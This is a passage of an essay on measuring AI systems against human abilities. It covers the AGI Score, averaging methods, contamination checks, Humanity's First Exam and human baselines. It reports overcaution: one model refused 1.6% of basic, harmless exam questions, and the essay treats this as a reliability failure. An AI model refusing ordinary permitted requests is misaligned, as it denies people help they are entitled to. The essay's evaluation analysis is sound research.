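GPT-5 lost many of the other points because it was much worse with images and sound than with text. It lost ten under vision and hearing, and six under working memory, where it got full marks for text. It probably also lost two under reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that models did worse than most people on Raven's matrices in pictures, but that the best ones scored 15 to 40 points higher with the same puzzles in words, which put them above most people. GPT-5's two points for induction were therefore very likely the two available for puzzles in words. About 18 of its 43 lost points came from trouble with images and sound, not counting the speed tests, several of which also use images or recordings.

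GPT-5's missing points for reasoning may have more to do with its visual perception than with its reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott support this explanation with an experiment on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles made of coloured grids. When an engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic, the models did much worse, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

GPT-5 often had partial success on the abilities where it scored zero. It got 0 out of 2 for visual reasoning, where one of the five benchmarks is SPACE, a test of spatial thinking. In the Center for AI Safety's own tests on part of SPACE, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, up from 43.8% for the earlier model GPT-4o. The requirement is 80%, and people average 88.9% on the same part. On MindCube, which tests whether a system can keep track of where things are around it, GPT-5 scored 59.7% and GPT-4o scored 38.8%, but the requirement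 is 90%. GPT-5 was further from the requirement for avoiding made-up facts, since it made something up on more than 30% of the SimpleQA questions and the limit was 5%. Anthropic's Claude models made things up much less often.

At the other end of the scale, scores are capped. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got three points for speed because they read, write and do arithmetic at least as fast as an educated adult. They are far faster, but being a hundred times faster earns the same point as matching the adult's speed. GPT-5 also got all ten points for mathematics, so no later model can score higher there.

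Early versions of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, and one sentence in the later version still does. The extra point was in working memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, reproduced the earlier scores with all their components. The other nine abilities in his tables add up to 53 points, so a total of 58 requires five for working memory. But the working-memory components add up to only four (two for text, none for sound, one for images and one for combining senses). The 58% therefore looks like an addition error that Hendrycks and colleagues later corrected.

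### Evidence from later systems

These scores are from 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and searches turn up no AGI Score for any later system. Later results exist for some tasks that GPT-5 failed, but they are only partial evidence and can't validly be added to the 57% to produce a new score.

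The best evidence is for adaptation. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which is correct, and learns only whether each choice was right or wrong. The rule later changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this test as related to ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments with no instructions and work out the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserved its reasoning between requests, and that it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC-AGI-3 is much harder than sorting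 cards, so Astra would very likely earn the single point for adaptation.

For visual reasoning and made-up facts, the available figures are from late 2025 and are less conclusive. Fourati reproduces a table of results that Google published with its model Gemini 3 Pro. On CharXiv, which tests understanding of charts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 69.5%. Gemini therefore met one of the five requirements for visual reasoning, but it needed all five to earn the two points. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, Gemini scored 72.1% and GPT-5.1 scored 34.9%. Gemini recalled many more facts, but the AGI Score requires a measure of how often a model makes something up instead of admitting that it doesn't know, and these results don't provide one.

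Full marks on all three components would be worth only seven points, and a single system would have to earn them, because combining the best results of several systems describes a system that nobody has built. AGI Society makes a similar point about Astra. Within days of declaring the AGI era, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only formalised and verified it.

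### From ten scores to one number

The AGI Score adds up the ten abilities, which is the same as taking their ordinary average. Under this rule, a point gained in mathematics fully makes up for a point lost in memory. Other averages are less forgiving. Many of them belong to one family, the generalized mean:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of abilities, x_i is the score for ability i, and p is a number the evaluator chooses. The evaluator raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. A lower p gives low scores more influence.

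With p = 1, the powers have no effect and the formula gives the ordinary average. GPT-5's scores are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%, which average 57%.

With p = 0.5, raising a score to the power p means taking its square root. The roots are 9.49, 10, 10, 8.37, 6.32, 0, 6.32, 6.32, 7.75 and 5.48. Their average is 7.005, and squaring that gives 49. This total is lower than the ordinary average of the scores because square roots rise more slowly as scores increase. Going from 0 to 25 adds 5 to the root, while going from 75 to 100 adds only 1.34.

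The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores. One of GPT-5's scores is 0, so its geometric mean is 0. GPT-5's result is also 0 for every negative p, including p = −1, which gives the harmonic mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

Fourati, who published his proposal in October 2025, the same month as the AGI Score, thinks the ordinary average is too lenient but that the geometric and harmonic means on their own are too harsh. His coherence measure averages over the whole range from p = −1 to p = 1:

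C = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

In practice he calculates M_p at many evenly spaced values of p and averages the results. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. For GPT-5 he used the earlier profile, which had an extra point for working memory. The corrected profile gives about 23%.

Zeros need special treatment because a negative power of zero is infinite. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. His published results are consistent with a value of one millionth of full marks. With this replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% instead of the true value of 0. With a number a hundred times smaller, it would have been 10%. No memory test could tell the two replacement values apart, yet the choice between them changes the score considerably, so the 16% is a poor measure of GPT-5.

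The coherence measure is less sensitive to the exact replacement because it also includes the positive values of p, but it is still very sensitive to the difference between no ability and almost none. The table compares GPT-5 with four invented profiles. In the table, the geometric mean uses true zeros and the coherence measure uses Fourati's replacement.

| Profile | Average (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Coherence measure |
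|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57% | 49% | 0% | 23% |
| GPT-5, but 1% for storage | 57% | 50% | 39% | 36% |
| GPT-5, but 30% for storage | 60% | 57% | 54% | 54% |
| 100% on nine abilities, 0% on one | 90% | 81% | 0% | 38% |
| 57% on all ten abilities | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |

Raising storage from 0% to 1% adds a tenth of a percentage point to GPT-5's average and 13 points to its coherence measure. The larger increase is hard to defend because evaluators can't reliably tell 0% from 1% using the AGI Score. Its smallest unit is one point, which is 10% of an ability, and most points depend on passing a threshold. For example, one storage task requires the system to name the items in a list after 48 hours with at least 90% accuracy. A system that remembered 60% of the list would get the same zero as a system that remembered nothing. The harsher averages therefore give the most weight to scores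 near zero, which the AGI Score measures worst.

### Choosing an average

The case for the ordinary average is mostly practical. Anyone can check it, and a change in the total can be traced to changes in individual abilities, as with the 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It rises with progress on any ability, whereas a score based on the weakest ability would have stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5 despite OpenAI's other improvements. Each ability is also capped at ten points, so superhuman skill in one area can't mask a failure in another as much as critics suggest.

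Fourati replies that the total score still hides too much. He argues that a complex system is limited by its weakest essential part, and that abilities in people depend on one another, so that poor working memory, for example, holds back reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, but this comparison fits poorly with a score that simply adds the components up. Reynolds's objection about speed and storage is the same complaint.

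This argument holds only to the extent that a given weakness limits the other abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, reading and writing but zero for long-term storage, so a lack of storage evidently doesn't disable the other abilities, at least on short tasks. It probably matters much more in a job that takes weeks. A rule that treats every zero as disabling is therefore too strict for short tasks, though it may be about right for jobs that long.

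The strict rule becomes less plausible when applied within each ability as well. Fourati does this in an appendix to argue that even his 24% is too high. GPT-5's hearing score then drops from 60% to about 1%, because it scored zero on speech sounds, rhythm and music. But GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech, and many people with no sense of rhythm hear well.

He also points out that the coherence measure agrees better with difficult benchmarks. GPT-5's 24% is fairly close to the 18% that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because a model's score depends on how hard the benchmark's designers made the questions, and one can find a benchmark to match almost any number. In the Google results table that Fourati reproduces, GPT-5.1 scored 94% on one set of competition mathematics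 problems and 1% on another.

The same table shows that the choice of average can change which of two systems scores higher. Across its 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has an ordinary average of 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 56.5%. By the geometric mean, Claude leads, 42% to 40%. The order changes mainly because of one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find things on a computer screen. Claude scored 36.2% on it and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5%. An evaluator who chose the average after seeing these results could therefore decide which system ranked higher.

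The total also depends on the weights. Doubling the weight of long-term storage would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 52%, and doubling the weight of mathematics would raise it to 61%. The weights within each ability are equally open to dispute. Transcribing speech is worth four points and planning only one, which seems hard to justify in a definition of general intelligence. If the five components of hearing counted equally, GPT-5's hearing score would fall from 60% to 33%.

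The choice of average and weights doesn't affect whether a system reaches 100%, because every average in the family gives 100% only when every ability is at 100%, provided no ability is left out. The choice matters when the threshold is lower. Khoja and Hiscott, for instance, forecast when a company will release a model with an AGI Score above 95%, and Khoja puts the chance at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. A system with only six of the ten points for long-term storage could pass that threshold with 96% on the ordinary average. Its coherence measure would be about 95%, and it might fail under DeepMind's approach, which sets a bar for each ability separately.

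An evaluator who needs a yes-or-no verdict should set a minimum score for each ability, as Burnell and colleagues do, because matching people across the whole list requires matching them on every ability. The ordinary average is adequate for following progress, but a score of 57% does not mean a system is 57% of the way to AGI in time or effort. The last ten points could take longer than the first ninety, particularly if they are for storage.

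For most other purposes, the profile is more useful than any single number, and Hendrycks and colleagues want it published with the total. Fourati agrees that one number is not enough, and wants developers to report both the ordinary average and a coherence measure. A good profile would also include the raw result behind each point. A score of 0 out of 2 for visual reasoning could mean that a system guessed at random or that it scored 79% on all five benchmarks. Printing GPT-5's 70.8% on part of SPACE beside its zero would show readers how far it fell short.

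## Building tests that measure the ability they name

The scoring depends on the tests. If a system fails a memory test only because it can't make out the pictures, no choice of weights or averages will correct its memory score. Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are good enough, partly because many of the best are public and models may have trained on them, so they set out criteria for new tasks. Each task should target a specific ability, and its questions should stay private. The tasks for each ability should vary in format and in how hard people find them.

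### Isolating one ability

Few tasks depend on a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. A test designer can't entirely remove the extra abilities, but can add a control task that needs the same abilities except the one being tested.

In one of the AGI Score's tests of working memory for sound, the grader plays five notes, plays them again with two swapped, and asks whether the sequences were the same. A system could fail because it lost track of the first sequence or because it can't tell the notes apart. A control could play two notes and ask which is higher, which needs hardly any memory. If the system gets 95% on the control and 50% on the sequences, which is what guessing would produce, its memory is probably at fault. If it gets 50% on both, the sequence test provides no evidence about its memory. GPT-5 scored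 zero for remembering sounds, but it also scored zero for musical judgment, which includes telling which of two notes is higher. The first zero may therefore be partly due to poor hearing, which would then be counted twice.

A test designed for people can also measure the wrong thing when a machine takes it. The AGI Score has one point for naming things quickly, and one requirement for that point is a Stroop effect below 90 milliseconds. The Stroop effect is the extra time a person takes to name the ink colour of a word when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. A system that took ten seconds over every word, matching or not, would have an effect of zero and meet the requirement. The grader would notice the slowness only by looking at the raw times, or by using the slideshow of objects that Hendrycks and colleagues also provide.

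### Keeping the questions private

A held-out test keeps its items private so that models cannot train on them. Burnell and colleagues want to keep strategies as well as answers out of the training data, because a system that has learned how to solve one kind of puzzle may show little general ability by solving another of that kind. ARC-AGI-3 has a hidden set of games for this reason, according to ARC Prize (2026).

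Contamination usually appears as a gap between scores on public and private questions of the same kind. Suppose a system scores 91% on 200 public questions and 72% on 200 private ones. Chance would very rarely produce a 19-point gap with that many questions, but the private set might be harder. If models trained before the public questions appeared score about the same on both sets, the sets are equally hard, and the new system has probably seen the public one.

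Unless evaluators run the model on their own computers, every private question passes through the servers of the company that built the model, and the company could keep it. A careful evaluator therefore holds some questions back and compares results on old private questions with results on new ones. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions, which is one reason Burnell and colleagues want an independent body to audit the tasks.

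### Difficulty and format

A test that is too easy or too hard for people distorts percentiles. Suppose 60% of a human sample gets every question right on an easy test. A system with a perfect score beats only the other 40%, so it lands at the 40th percentile, below the median, however able it is. Counting each tie as half a win would put it at the 70th percentile, but the test still wouldn't show whether the system was average or exceptional. On a very hard test where 70% of people score zero, one lucky answer puts a system at the 70th percentile. A small trial is enough to reveal either problem, because many people will score at the same end of the scale.

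Burnell and colleagues want each set of tasks to include some that test the limits of human ability and some that people find easy but AI systems find hard. The difficulty also has to match the human standard being used. Hendrycks and colleagues test working memory for text with short lists. They mention Michelangelo as a related benchmark, but it uses very long sequences and is much harder. A system could do badly on Michelangelo and still match people at remembering and rearranging a short list.

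The format of a question can also raise or lower scores, for both people and machines. Burnell and colleagues recommend mixing multiple-choice questions with open ones, text with images, and single questions with tasks that take several steps. If the different formats measure the same ability, their scores should agree after correcting for guessing. For example, a system that knows 40% of the answers on a test with four options per question will guess a quarter of the rest correctly and score 55%. Without the options, it will score 40%, so guessing explains the 15-point gap.

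If the same system scored 80% with the options, it might be recognising answers it couldn't produce by itself, or using clues in the options, such as the right one usually being the longest. The designer can check for clues by showing it the options without the questions. A score well above 25% means the options contain clues to the answers.

### Testing long-term memory

The AGI Score's tests of long-term memory storage show how much a test designer has to control. The nine tasks cover material such as names and faces, a user's preferences, the plot of a story and the layout of a diagram. In one of the simplest, the grader shows the system a list of 10 to 20 words, then gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The grader then opens a new session with external tools off and asks for the words in any order. To pass, the system needs at least 90% recall (the share of the listed words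 that it names) and at least 90% precision (the share of the words it names that are on the list).

Each condition blocks a different way of passing without long-term memory.

| Condition | What it rules out | How a breach shows in the results |
|---|---|---|
| New material | Knowing the answers from training | A copy of the system that never saw the material also does well |
| New session | Rereading the list in the model's input | The score collapses when the grader clears the input |
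| 48 hours' worth of other experiences | Holding the list only until something else comes along | The score falls steeply as the grader adds material |
| External tools off | Looking the list up in saved notes or online | The score collapses when the grader deletes the notes |
| 90% recall | Naming only one or two words | Few words, nearly all correct |
| 90% precision | Naming hundreds of likely words | Most of the list, among many wrong words |

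The phrase "48 hours' worth" matters because waiting two days does nothing to a model whose network stays the same between sessions. But new experiences can interfere with old memories, especially in a system that learns by changing its own network. The grader has to decide how much material to use. A person reading 250 words a minute for 48 hours would read 720,000 words, and some models can take in about that much text at once. If a harness copied the earlier sessions into the new one, such a model might pass by rereading them. The grader can prevent this by using more material than fits in the model's input.

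With a list of 15 words, the system has to name at least 14, because 13 is only 87%. If it names 14 correctly and adds one word that wasn't on the list, its precision is 14/15, or 93%, and it passes. With two extra words its precision is 14/16, or 87.5%, and it fails.

A single 15-word list is too short to give a dependable result. A system with an 85% chance of remembering each word, independently of the others, would still name at least 14 of the 15 about 32% of the time. A better system, with a 95% chance per word, would name fewer than 14 about 17% of the time. If the grader used ten lists and applied the 90% rule to all 150 words together, the weaker system would pass only about 5% of the time and the better one would almost never fail.

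The test of names and faces includes faces the system has never seen, so that it can't do well by always offering a name. To test whether the system remembers a preference, such as always using the Oxford comma, the grader waits for a week's worth of experiences and then requests an ordinary piece of writing. The grader doesn't mention the rule, because a reminder would make this a test of following instructions instead of memory.

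Hendrycks and colleagues specify a new 3,000-word story for the story test, but they don't require an unfamiliar film for the film test. A model could answer questions about a famous film from plot summaries in its training data. The same problem affects their working-memory questions about *Wicked* and *Star Wars*. In one trick question, the grader asks what Ben Kenobi gives as Darth Vader's "midochlorian" count, which he never mentions in the film. This can expose a model that makes up an answer, but not one that has read a detailed summary. Putting the same questions to a system that hasn't watched the film would be a better check.

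### Solving the dataset and solving the task

A company could train a model specifically to store lists of words, and the model might then pass the list test but still forget every story and every face. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish solving the dataset, meaning a particular collection of questions, from solving the task. They apply this distinction to their own sample questions too, since a system could answer all of them without having the ability being tested. A high score on one kind of question with low scores on closely related kinds is a sign that a model has solved only the dataset, which is a good reason to have nine memory tasks instead of one.

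Changing the questions, which is the AGI Score's check for memorisation, can expose the same problem within a single dataset. One of the AGI Score's arithmetic questions comes from GSM8K, a public collection of school problems. In it, Janet has 22 green pens and 10 yellow ones, then buys six bags of nine blue pens and two bags of six red pens, giving her 98 pens in total. An evaluator can change Janet to Omar and the pens to marbles without changing the answer. A system that gets the original right and this version wrong was probably relying on the wording.

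The evaluator can also change six bags to seven, which makes the answer 107. This change is more revealing because the wrong answers are informative too. Suppose a system gets 30 of 100 altered questions wrong. If 24 of those 30 wrong answers match the answers to the original questions, the system is almost certainly recalling the originals, because arithmetic errors would produce scattered answers and few would match.

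Neither method is conclusive. Rewording a question can accidentally make it harder, so the evaluator needs to know how much rewording lowers scores when the model could not have memorised the original. A company can also train a model on thousands of reworded versions, and rewording will then no longer reveal memorisation. The evaluator then needs new questions that test the same ability in a different way.

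### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built this kind of variation into *Humanity's First Exam*. The team, which is mostly from Google DeepMind and includes Burnell, wanted to measure how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or the layout of a picture, but should require the same skill and be equally hard. In one family, the model lists the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign.

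The team began with a trial set of 500 questions in five broad areas and found that a single question often mixed several skills, so they divided the areas into 23 narrower skills and wrote new questions for each. They kept a question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This produced 315 complete families, each made up of an original question and its variants. They dropped 64 families because fewer than three of four people could answer the original question. An audit then removed another 115, nearly half of those remaining, for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong official answers and variants that had changed the task. Without such an audit, a designer may blame a system for many errors that are really in the test.

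Kelly and colleagues then gave each question to 18 models six times. Their main measure is the chance that a model answers correctly on all of 16 tries, four for each question in a family. If a model gets c of its six tries right on one question, the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. For six correct tries this is 15/15, or 1. For five it is 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. A model that makes one mistake in 24 tries therefore has an ordinary accuracy of 96% on that family but a consistency score of only 33%.

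The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but their consistency scores averaged 86%. The table gives the results for four of the 18 models.

| Model | Correct on one try | At least one of four tries correct | All four tries correct | All 16 tries in a family correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
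| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Flash-Lite and Astra have low consistency scores for different reasons. In about 31% of cases, Flash-Lite gives both right and wrong answers across four tries at the same question. Astra does this in only 0.4% of cases, but it gets about 11 of the 544 questions wrong almost every time. Testers could find Flash-Lite's weakness by repeating a question, but they need the variants to find most of Astra's.

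Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks because they lack the underlying ability, since the models solved nearly every family of tasks at least once. This conclusion is too generous, because a model counts as having solved a family if it gives just one correct answer in 16 tries, on any of four different questions. Astra could fail one of the four questions every time and still meet that standard. If it did, it would probably lack something that question requires, even if the question looks almost the same as the other three.

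The results within families also show that judging an ability by one question is risky. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries but gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined, even though the team had checked that all four followed the same logic. An evaluator who used only one of the four would have concluded either that most models lacked the skill or that most had it, depending on the question.

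Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. This is partly because 58% of the exam's questions include an image. But the top nine models also had consistency scores of 64 to 89% on families with images, compared with 83 to 97% on those with text alone. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. An evaluator who wants to test reasoning should therefore avoid presenting questions as pictures, or at least include a text version.

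A model can fail a question because it refuses to answer, not because it lacks the ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its tries, although the questions were basic and harmless. Counting these refusals as errors lowered its consistency score from about 67% to 63%. Kelly and colleagues count them because they think models should not refuse such questions. That is reasonable in a test of reliability, but an evaluator testing a cognitive ability should report refusals separately.

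The exam also gives evidence about memorisation. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. When the team required four correct answers out of four, the 12 best models' scores on the original questions and on the variants differed by at most 4.5 points. Memorisation can't explain much of that difference because the originals were new. The difference is therefore a rough guide to how far scores can move when careful writers vary a question, so a drop of 20 points on a public benchmark would need another explanation.

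The team published 112 questions and withheld 432 to keep the exam useful. Models rank in nearly the same order on the published questions as on the full exam (correlation 0.97). Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google is also running a public contest until December 15 to find more everyday questions that models get wrong. Collecting questions this way keeps the exam from becoming too easy, but it makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary questions, because designers keep only the questions that some model has failed. The 86% also has no comparable human score, since the volunteers answered only the original questions, once each.

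### Tests for the neglected abilities

Humanity's First Exam mostly tests vision, mathematics and reasoning. To fill other gaps, Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 hackathon in March 2026 on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. Entrants had a month to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, and could try them on various leading models. The two best entries for each ability were to receive $10,000 each, and the four best overall $25,000 each. An entrant in the executive functions track explains in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) that general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is solving a new problem or matching patterns from its training data.

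According to an opinion piece, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, the results came out on June 1. One grand prize went to Eros GenAI for GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News complained that another $25,000 winner was plainly AI-generated. The piece doesn't name that entry or identify a fault in its questions, so the complaint is weak evidence about the quality of the test. An AI-generated test can still be valid, so it should be judged by the same checks as any other test.

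Those checks are especially important for metacognition, because a system can appear to know its limits without doing so. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first reports 70% confidence every time. Its confidence is right on average, but doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The second is 90% confident about 70 of its answers, of which 63 are right, and 23% confident about the other 30, of which 7 are right. Its confidence is just as accurate on average, and also shows which answers are more likely to be right. A test that compared only average confidence with average accuracy would give both systems full marks. To measure metacognition, the designer also has to check whether a system is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

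## Measuring people on the same tasks

A system's score of 71% on a set of reasoning problems shows little about how it compares with people until people have tried the same problems. Burnell and colleagues think earlier efforts to measure progress toward AGI, including the AGI Score, lack robust comparisons with people. They propose giving every task to a large, representative sample of adults as well as to the AI systems.

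### Giving people the same test

Under the proposal, people get the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools as the AI systems. Otherwise, different conditions could explain a difference in scores. For example, people answering history questions from memory would do worse than equally knowledgeable people who could search the web.

Some test conditions can't be identical for people and models. A language model receives text directly as data, whereas a person has to make out the letters on a page or screen. Burnell and colleagues regard the model's version as an easier form of reading, so they would expect an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

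Seemingly minor details of how people are tested can change how AI models compare with them. For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 960 questions about pictures from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. A hundred people answered them online. Each picture appeared either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person wanted, and people saw the question either before the picture or only afterwards. They got 67% right when they glimpsed the picture before seeing the question, and 81% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. On one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat the people who had the question first and unlimited time.

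Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first and not limiting the viewing time, because this is closest to how models take such tests. Even then, the display can lower people's scores. V\* is a benchmark about small details in large images, and its designers reported that people got 99% right. Kang and colleagues' participants got 61% at best, when guessing would give 50%. The details were probably too small to make out on a fixed-size image. A model that scored 70% would beat the 61% baseline without necessarily seeing better than people do.

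Readers can allow for such problems only if evaluators describe what they did. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions, and any differences from the AI's test. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives a benchmark full points for reporting human performance only if its designers also explain how they measured it.

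Actual practice is much worse, at least for benchmarks that ask questions about images. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind. They found no human baseline in 52 of them, and 28 of the other 49 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one report mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but nobody can reproduce them from the reports.

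### Recruiting people and keeping them trying

The organisation ARC Prize has run two of the larger human studies for AI benchmarks. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each participant received about $130, plus $5 for every game they completed. At $130 a session, testing 400 people once would cost $52,000 in fees, and testing each of them in ten sessions, one per ability, would cost $520,000. In ARC Prize's earlier study in San Diego, only 70% of those who registered came (ARC Prize, 2025).

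These samples were not representative in the way Burnell and colleagues want. The participants varied in age, education and occupation, but ARC Prize did not select them to match the population, and weekday sessions in one city favour people who live nearby and have the time. In the San Diego study, performance was not clearly related to any background factor that participants reported, such as occupation or experience with mathematics. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how people who didn't volunteer would have performed.

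Participants also need a reason to keep trying, and the way they are paid can discourage persistence. The online critique *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that people with a fixed 90 minutes and $5 per solution earn most by quickly abandoning hard puzzles. Some participants in the later study, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), did roughly this, rushing through the games and dropping the difficult ones. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes this to a misunderstanding of the incentives and excludes those sessions, but the participants may have understood the incentives. Even among the remaining failed attempts, half lasted less than six minutes, although staff didn't ask people to stop until after 20 minutes. Some of the failures therefore reflect a lack of patience, which is much less of a problem when testing a machine. Paying for effort on a fixed set of tasks would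 reduce this problem.

Practice can distort a baseline in the other direction by improving people's results. Many people had played early versions of the games online, but ARC Prize did not use their results for scoring because some might have played anonymously before logging in. In the controlled study, each person was new to each game and had one attempt at it.

### Building a percentile profile

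After people and systems have taken the tests, the evaluator gives each of them one score per ability. The simplest method is to average the results of that ability's tasks, but this can mislead if people's scores vary more on some tasks than on others. Suppose people average 80% on logic puzzles, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 points, and 50% on analogies, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A system that scores 70% on both is above the overall human average of 65%. But it is two standard deviations below the human average on logic puzzles and one above it on analogies, so averaging those distances places the system below the average person.

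Burnell and colleagues also suggest using item-response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. These models let evaluators compare people who answered different questions, so nobody has to take the entire test.

The evaluator then counts how many people the system beats on each ability. Suppose 400 people take the reasoning tasks and the system's 71% is higher than the scores of 232 of them. It is at the 58th percentile of the sample. Another 400 people would give a slightly different answer, and a 95% confidence interval shows roughly how different. If p is the share of people beaten and n is the number of people, the interval is approximately

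p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here the interval is 58% ± 4.8 points, or about 53% to 63%, so the system appears to be above the median person. With only 100 people, the interval would be about 48% to 68%, and the evaluator couldn't rule out that the system was below the median.

This calculation treats the system's 71% as exact, but the system might score differently if it repeated the tasks. Suppose repeated runs put its average score between 68% and 74%. A score of 68% would beat 198 of the 400 people, and 74% would beat 264, so this uncertainty alone covers the 49.5th to the 66th percentile, or about 8.25 points either way. The two sources of error are independent, so the evaluator combines them by adding their squares and taking the square root:

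√(4.8² + 8.25²) ≈ 9.5

The full interval is therefore about 48.5 to 67.5, which is twice as wide as before and includes the median. Running the system more times would narrow the interval without recruiting more people.

More runs or more people would not correct a bad test or a biased sample. Burnell and colleagues list task quality, construct validity and the randomness of AI systems as sources of uncertainty, but the formula leaves out the first two. If the reasoning tasks mostly test eyesight, the percentile can be wrong even when the interval is very narrow.

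### What three profiles would show

Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with three hypothetical systems. They interpret System A's position below the human median on at least one ability as a sign of significant cognitive weaknesses, and expect it to struggle in at least some real-world settings. That is too harsh for a system just below the median, since, under the earlier assumptions about people's abilities, about ten people in eleven would also be below the median on at least one. The evaluator should report how far below the median the system is, because the 3rd percentile and the 48th support different conclusions.

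System B is above the median on all ten abilities, and Burnell and colleagues expect such a system to do well in many real-world settings. Showing that a system has this profile takes a large human sample, because the whole interval for every ability has to be above the 50th percentile. Suppose a system's true position is the 55th percentile on all ten. With 400 people, the interval for any one ability would be entirely above the median only about half the time, and all ten intervals would almost never be above it together. The evaluator would need about 1,800 people for a 90% chance that all ten are, even if the system's own scores were exact and the errors for different abilities were independent.

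In the paper's illustration, System C beats everyone in the sample on every ability, although the text describes it as reaching the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues would say that such a system can match almost anyone in the sample. They want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions about humanity, because even a representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

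The sample also has to be large enough to support a claim about the 99th percentile. If exactly 1% of the population were better than the system, the chance that none of 299 randomly chosen people beat it would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. To show with 95% confidence that it is above the 99th percentile on even one ability, the system therefore has to outscore everyone in a random sample of at least 299 people. Outscoring everyone in a sample of 100 shows, with the same confidence, only that it is above about the 97th percentile.

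### How people can score both 100% and 60%

The ARC-AGI tests don't cover a full list of abilities, but their published human results show how much a comparison between AI systems and people depends on the meaning of "human level". Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few coloured grids before and after an unexplained change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to one or more new grids.

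Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report testing 407 people over 515 sessions. People worked alone at computers, with up to 34 in the room, and made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 candidate grids. A task could enter the benchmark only if at least two people solved one or more of its grids within their first two tries. On average, about nine or ten people attempted each task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

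Several human scores have come out of this one study.

| Human score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 100% | At least two people solved every task, at least in part, within two tries |
| 75% | Average success rate when every task counts equally |
| 66% | Share of attempted grids that people solved |
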